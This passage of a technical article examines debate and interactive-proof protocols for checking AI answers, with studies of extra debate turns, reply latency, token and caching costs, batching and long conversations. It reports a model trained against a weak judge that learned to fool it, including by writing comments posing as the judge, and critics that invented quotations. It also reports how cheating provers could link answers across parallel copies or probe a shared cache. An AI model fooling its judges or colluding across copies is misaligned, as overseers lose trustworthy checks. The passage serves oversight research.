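| Any prover | d levels, each of which may depend on the answers in earlier levels | Proportional to d × D |
| Provers with limited computing power | Any number of levels | Constant |

The levels add rounds because the verifier has to work backwards through them. It first checks that the output follows from the expert's supposed answers, which leaves it with a few questions and answers from each level to verify. It can put those questions to the expert, but it must also check that the computation would really produce them. The last level's questions depend on the answers in earlier levels, so the verifier needs another proof, and this repeats back to the first level. With D = 100 and five levels, the number of rounds is proportional to 500 instead of 100.

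The prover also has to send, at the start, a short checksum of every level's questions and answers. Otherwise, it could wait to see what the verifier checks and then choose among several slightly different lists of questions and answers.

The constant-round protocol replaces this backward search with cryptography. The prover uses a hash function to commit to the whole list, so the verifier can spot-check any part of it without first working through the later levels. The rewindable protocol of Guan and colleagues uses no cryptography, and its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size.

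Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A verifier could convert a large database into this form, and would then need to query the database only once. The computation wouldn't have to tolerate wrong answers. The number of rounds is constant up to logarithmic factors, but this protocol too is sound only against limited provers.

### Do extra turns help real judges?

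Early experiments gave little reason to expect longer debates to help much. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe two 2022 studies in which neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved human judges' accuracy on reading questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study, also led by Kenton, had mixed results when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

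*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested rebuttals directly, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In full debates, the proposer and critic then had two rounds of speeches. They wrote at the same time in each round, so neither saw the other's new speech. A shorter version left out the rebuttals. In both versions, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

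In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with a full debate than with a proposer arguing alone. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In those three pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

In the other two pairings, debate didn't help, and adding rebuttals didn't change that. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. With one pair of models, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one.

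The choice of tasks may explain why one critique was enough. A wrong program fails on some input, and once the critic names that input, the judge can try it. Such questions need only an answer and an objection, like the schedule that had to survive one breakdown. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions that need a longer exchange. It also can't show whether alternating speeches would have worked better, because all the debates used simultaneous ones.

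Kenton and colleagues tested the value of extra turns in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Flash Lite, as its reward. In the one-turn version, the judge saw only the model's solution. The two-turn version added a critique, and the three-turn version also added a rebuttal from the solver. The same model learned to be both solver and critic, with limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques and rebuttals.

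Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

In preliminary experiments, adding a rebuttal as a third turn brought no further benefit with this judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, three turns did better than two, and two did better than one. Accuracy with the weakened judge and three turns was almost the same as with the normal judge and two turns. This fits the explanation that a rebuttal is most useful when the judge can't check the critique on its own.

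With the weakened judge, critics often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem. In three-turn debates, the solvers responded with capital letters, bold type and accusations. The judge focused more on the mathematics in these debates, but the extra turn also gave the model another chance to learn persuasion.

In other experiments, models discussed a question and revised their answers without a judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions. Most of the improvement in their majority answer came by the fourth round, and later rounds added little. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tried one to five rounds with a pair of models and got its best accuracy, 79.7%, after one round. In longer discussions, one of the models sometimes got stuck in a loop.

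*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found much larger gains when two judges debated each other's verdicts for up to three rounds of rebuttals. When a very small model debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. Similar judges gained at most five points. Some of the gain may have come from later verdicts being easier to parse, because the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't parse a judge's first verdict and didn't log how often this happened. The paper treats the result as only suggestive.

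The effect of a rebuttal can also depend on the task. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many answers and keeping those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs in the language Lean, where giving the model more time to think worked better. The main experiment had only 28 questions.

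Arcadia Alignment could not practically test much longer debates, because every additional turn multiplies the number of possible conversations. For each question, the group sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals to every critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the debating model, 50,000 of them for rebuttals.

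## What a round costs in time and context

Sixty rounds can take a fraction of a second or most of a day, depending on how quickly the prover replies and who reads the replies. The time for one round has four parts:

- w, the wait while the question reaches the server and the model processes the prompt
- g, the time the model takes to generate its reply, including any hidden reasoning
- d, the time the judge takes to read the reply
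- j, the time the judge takes to reach a verdict or choose the next question

A verifier can schedule n runs of r rounds each in four ways. A *session* here is one conversation with one instance of the model.

| Schedule | Total time with one judge |
|---|---|
| In sequence, all in one conversation | nr(w + g + d + j) |
| In sequence, each run in a fresh session | nr(w + g + d + j) |
| Together, with all n questions in one batched prompt per round | r(w + ng) + nr(d + j) |
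| Together, each run in its own fresh session | r(w + g) + nr(d + j) |

Batching saves less time than it seems to, because the model writes the n answers in a batch one after another and the verifier has to wait for all of them in every round. Generating the answers simultaneously requires separate sessions.

If a model takes 15 seconds per round (3 for waiting and 12 for generating), the model's part of 20 three-round runs takes 20 × 3 × 15 = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, in sequence. With 20 simultaneous sessions, it takes 45 seconds. A judge who takes 20 seconds to read each reply and 10 to judge it adds 30 seconds per reply.

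| Schedule | Model's part | Judges' part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, either way | 15 min | 30 min | 45 min |
| One batched prompt per round | 12 min | 30 min | 42 min |
| Simultaneous sessions, 1 judge | 45 s | 30 min | 31 min |
| Simultaneous sessions, 5 judges | 45 s | 6 min | 7 min |
| Simultaneous sessions, 20 judges | 45 s | 90 s | 2 min |

Running the sessions simultaneously cuts the model's time by 95%, but the total time falls by only about a third because one judge still has to read 60 replies. A single judge can reduce the waiting a little more by reading one session's reply while the others are generating theirs. To go much faster, the verifier needs more judges, though 20 human judges still spend 30 minutes of working time in total. If the judge is a trusted model, the verifier can start more instances of it.

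### How long models take to reply

Fifteen seconds is quick for a model that reasons before it answers. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), agents that looked up financial data took 25 to 45 seconds per query with reasoning on. OpenAI's model took 9.9 seconds without reasoning and 31.2 with it.

Most of a round's delay comes from generating text. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median time to the first visible word of an answer was between 1 and 2 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and between 22 and 53 seconds at the highest. OpenAI's guide *Latency optimization* gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the delay, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. The guide's worked example uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

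A verifier that runs many sessions at once must wait for the slowest reply, so the average reply time can understate how long a round takes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed 866 responses from each of four models on engineering questions. Grok 4 had the lowest median, 32.0 seconds, but a quarter of its responses took more than 130.6 seconds and the slowest took 508. If 20 simultaneous replies followed that distribution independently, the chance of all of them arriving within 130.6 seconds would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower mean than Grok 4, at 57.6 seconds. At that average, 60 sequential rounds would take almost an hour.

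These models date from 2025, but newer ones are not necessarily quicker, since they often do more work per reply. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that one of its long agent tasks would take Claude Fable 5 about 28.5 minutes. The model generated roughly 139,000 tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word) at 91 tokens per second, and its tools ran for about 3 minutes. Twenty such tasks would take nine and a half hours in sequence, or about half an hour in simultaneous sessions if all of them ran at the average speed.

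### Half a million rounds in a second

Rounds are slow here because of the work done in each one. In their speed-of-light experiment, Alikhani and colleagues ran about half a million rounds in roughly one second. Their protocol needs 5Ek rounds to reduce the error to e⁻ᵏ for a graph with E lines. With 1,097 lines and k = 100, that is 548,500 rounds, which would take 95 days at 15 seconds each.

They did the experiment at two distances.

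| Distance between the provers | Time for light to cross | Longest exchange | Rounds per second | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | 500,000 | About 1 s |
| 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | 300,000 | About 2 s |

Each round takes little time, communication or computation. Waiting takes nanoseconds because each verifier device sits next to its prover. In the protocol from *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP*, which the experiment simplified, each prover replies with two digits, each with three possible values. The provers look up most of what they need in memory and finish the calculation in 8 nanoseconds, and a computer checks the answers. Short answers are also necessary for security, because with the provers 60 metres apart, a reply only 9 nanoseconds later would give a signal time to travel between them.

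Memory is the scarce resource in this setting because honest provers need shared random numbers for every round and can't exchange them once the rounds begin. The simplest method would store one three-valued digit for each of the graph's 588 points in each round, or about 320 million digits in total. Alikhani and colleagues used error-correcting codes to store far fewer. In *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, the provers store all their random numbers while they are together in a secure place, then move apart.

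### Paying for the same text again

A language model has no memory of a conversation apart from the text it receives. With each new message, the whole conversation so far becomes the input again. A long conversation therefore requires a lot of processing even if every question is short.

Let each of 20 one-round runs add 1,000 tokens of input, and ignore the replies. In a single conversation, the first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The model therefore processes

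1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens.

Twenty fresh sessions process 20,000 tokens in total, and so does one batched prompt. Replies of 500 tokens each would add another 95,000 tokens to the single conversation, because each reply is included in every later input.

The gap between fresh sessions and a single conversation widens quickly, because the number of tokens processed in the conversation grows with the square of the number of runs. With an error of 0.9 per run, the verifier needs 264 runs to reduce the error to 2⁻⁴⁰. Fresh sessions then process 264,000 tokens, while a single conversation processes about 35 million. The last request in that conversation would contain 264,000 tokens. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for GPT-5.6 requests just above that size, over 272,000 tokens, while Claude models have a flat price. With an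 error of 0.99, a conversation with the required 2,759 runs would not fit into either family's context window of about a million tokens.

Fresh sessions lose most of this advantage when every run needs the same background material. If the 20 questions are about a 50,000-token contract, each session has to load the contract before answering.

| Schedule | Input without a contract | Input with the contract |
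|---|---|---|
| One growing conversation | 210,000 tokens | 1,210,000 tokens |
| Fresh sessions, in sequence or together | 20,000 tokens | 1,020,000 tokens |
| One batched prompt | 20,000 tokens | 70,000 tokens |

### What caching changes

Model providers reduce this cost with *prompt caching*. A model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt. The provider can save the results for the beginning of the prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text.

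According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, saving text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 10% of the normal price on most models and less on the newest ones (5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2). OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price to save text for its default 30 minutes, and 5% or 10% of the normal price to read it on its recent models. Google Cloud takes 90% off the price of cached tokens, and charges for storage if the customer creates the cache explicitly.

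The next table shows what the contract example costs on Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens. It assumes that each fresh session reuses the contract and that the growing conversation also saves each new question.

| Schedule | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| One growing conversation | $4.84 | $0.58 |
| Fresh sessions | $4.08 | $0.52 |
| One batched prompt | $0.28 | $0.28 |

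Without caching, keeping the runs separate costs $3.80 more than putting them in one prompt. With caching, the difference is 24 cents.

The saving depends on timing, because a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started. If 20 sessions started at the same instant, they would all miss the cache. If each also incurred the charge for saving the contract, the input would cost about $5.08, more than with no caching. Anthropic advises waiting for the first response to start before sending the other requests. On its recent models, OpenAI lets customers prepare the cache beforehand without generating a reply.

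A slow judge can cause the same problem when questions are sent in sequence. Each request that uses the cache restarts the five minutes, but they are counted from the start of the request, so generating the reply uses up part of them. A person who sends a question every six minutes would pay to save the contract again each time. Anthropic's one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price to fill, but it would bring the total down to about 67 cents.

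Caching works well with isolation if the cached text ends before the first question. Each session then starts from the state the model was in after reading the contract. In a growing conversation, the cache also holds the earlier questions and answers, and the model can still use them. Cached text takes up as much of the context window as uncached text, and at OpenAI it still counts towards the tokens-per-minute limit.

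A shared cache can also leak information. OpenAI describes how someone could submit guesses and use cache hits to find out whether matching text had been submitted before. A prover with access to the verifier's account could test guesses about another copy's question this way, unless the verifier gives each copy a separate cache key.

### Many questions in one prompt

Batching still takes the least time and context, but it can make the answers worse. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) gave models single questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in all three attempts. They then put several of these questions into one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Smaller open models generally lost more.

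The models reasoned less about each question in a batch, even though they had plenty of room left in their context windows. For k questions in one prompt, the reasoning per question was typically about k^(−0.54) times as long as for a single question, though the exponent varied widely between models and datasets. At that rate, each question gets 29% of its usual reasoning in a batch of ten and 20% in a batch of 20. The effect was worst for questions that needed long reasoning on their own.

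If generation time shrinks in the same proportion, a batch of 20 takes about four times as long to generate as a single answer, so the model's part of the batched schedule in the earlier example falls from 12 minutes to about two and a half. The verifier gets the answers sooner because the model does less reasoning for each one.

Suppose an honest model answers ten batched questions and has an independent 7% chance of getting each one wrong. It answers all ten correctly with probability 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, so the verifier would have to allow some failures.

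Li and colleagues found that batching didn't lower accuracy on questions that need little reasoning. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), batches of 15 cut token use per question from about 3,800 to about 840 while accuracy rose, because the models stopped rechecking simple answers. Li and colleagues measured which questions each model could answer accurately in a batch and grouped those together, which cut generated tokens by 43% on average without lowering accuracy. A verifier that can test its questions beforehand could do the same, at least with honest provers.

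If a trusted model reads many replies in one prompt, its accuracy matters too. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) had five small open models grade 2,000 items per task, alone and in random batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed far fewer. For four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, shuffling changed 6–15% of the decisions.

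A check of overall accuracy would have missed these changes. Some decisions moved one way and some the other, so the models' ability to separate good items from bad ones hardly changed. On star ratings for reviews, where the right answer is usually obvious, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed. Even after taking a majority over 15 different batches, 8–18% of the decisions still differed from the verdicts the models gave to single items. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared instructions, which keeps most of the saving.

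### Long conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took the instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem, split them into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the full instructions at once. When the models received all the pieces in a single prompt, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the change in wording alone could not explain the drop.

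The models could still do the tasks on a good attempt. Their performance in the best tenth of conversations fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad conversations more than doubled. They tended to guess missing details early and then stick to those guesses.

A series of independent checks doesn't have this problem, because every question is complete. Laban and colleagues tested a similar case by asking two models to translate a document two sentences at a time, and found no decline. The 39% figure is more relevant to a single run with several rounds, in which an honest prover has to combine what it learns from each round. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a failure to convey what the user wants, and reduced it with a method that addresses this failure, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. A verifier can likewise restate the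 claim and the relevant earlier answers in each question, though this makes the prompt longer.

More recent experiments still find a decline, though it varies between models:

- *TurnWise* (2026) found that even GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversations than on comparable single prompts.
- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 238 medical conversations based on real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the third.
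- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) let models look up documents as they answered. Most still did worse over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

The medical result may partly reflect harder follow-up questions, since the later questions were not the same as the first ones.

A long history can also keep a model from using earlier evidence. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models for this problem. GPT-5 succeeded on 76 of 100 questions in all three conditions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse as the history grew. On 26 questions, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right at first, wrong deep in the history, and right again after the software condensed the conversation, so it had evidently not lost the ability to answer them.

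A model's verdicts can also drift when it judges many items in one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models with 84,088 requests and found that earlier verdicts shifted later ones by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items the model was unsure about, and earlier negative verdicts had more influence than positive ones.

This drift affects soundness, whereas a prover's ordinary mistakes mainly hurt honest provers. The proof that errors multiply across sequential runs requires each run to have an error of at most v, whatever happened before it. A judge that has just approved 19 replies in a row might be more lenient with the twentieth, so its error could exceed a v measured with a fresh judge. Using a fresh judge for each run removes this risk.

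### Accidental and deliberate links

A cheating prover gains from parallel copies by making its successes on them happen together. The experiments above show that answers in the same prompt influence each other, but they don't show a model using this influence to get a false claim accepted.

Xie and Alanwar come closest to showing the mechanism. They edited a batch while the model was partway through it. Replacing the verdicts it had already written with those from another batch changed 7–23% of the decisions, and replacing the neighbouring items changed 9–26%. So the information a linked strategy needs reaches the later answers. But these models were grading other people's text, and linking the verdicts offered no advantage.

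Successes can also coincide without any strategy. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), nine models each handled 2,620 simulated conversations with three requests apiece. The best model resolved 69.6% of the requests. If its successes had been independent, it would have resolved all three requests in at most 0.696³, or 34%, of the conversations. It did so in 39.8%, probably because some conversations were easier than others. A verifier therefore can't conclude that a prover is cheating just because its passes and failures cluster.

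Feige's game would give a cleaner test, because provers can raise their chance of winning two parallel copies from 1/4 to 1/2 by linking their answers across the copies. In 400 trials, models that kept the copies separate would win both at most 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Winning both 150 times would be strong evidence that they had linked their answers, and their written reasoning might show whether they had planned to.
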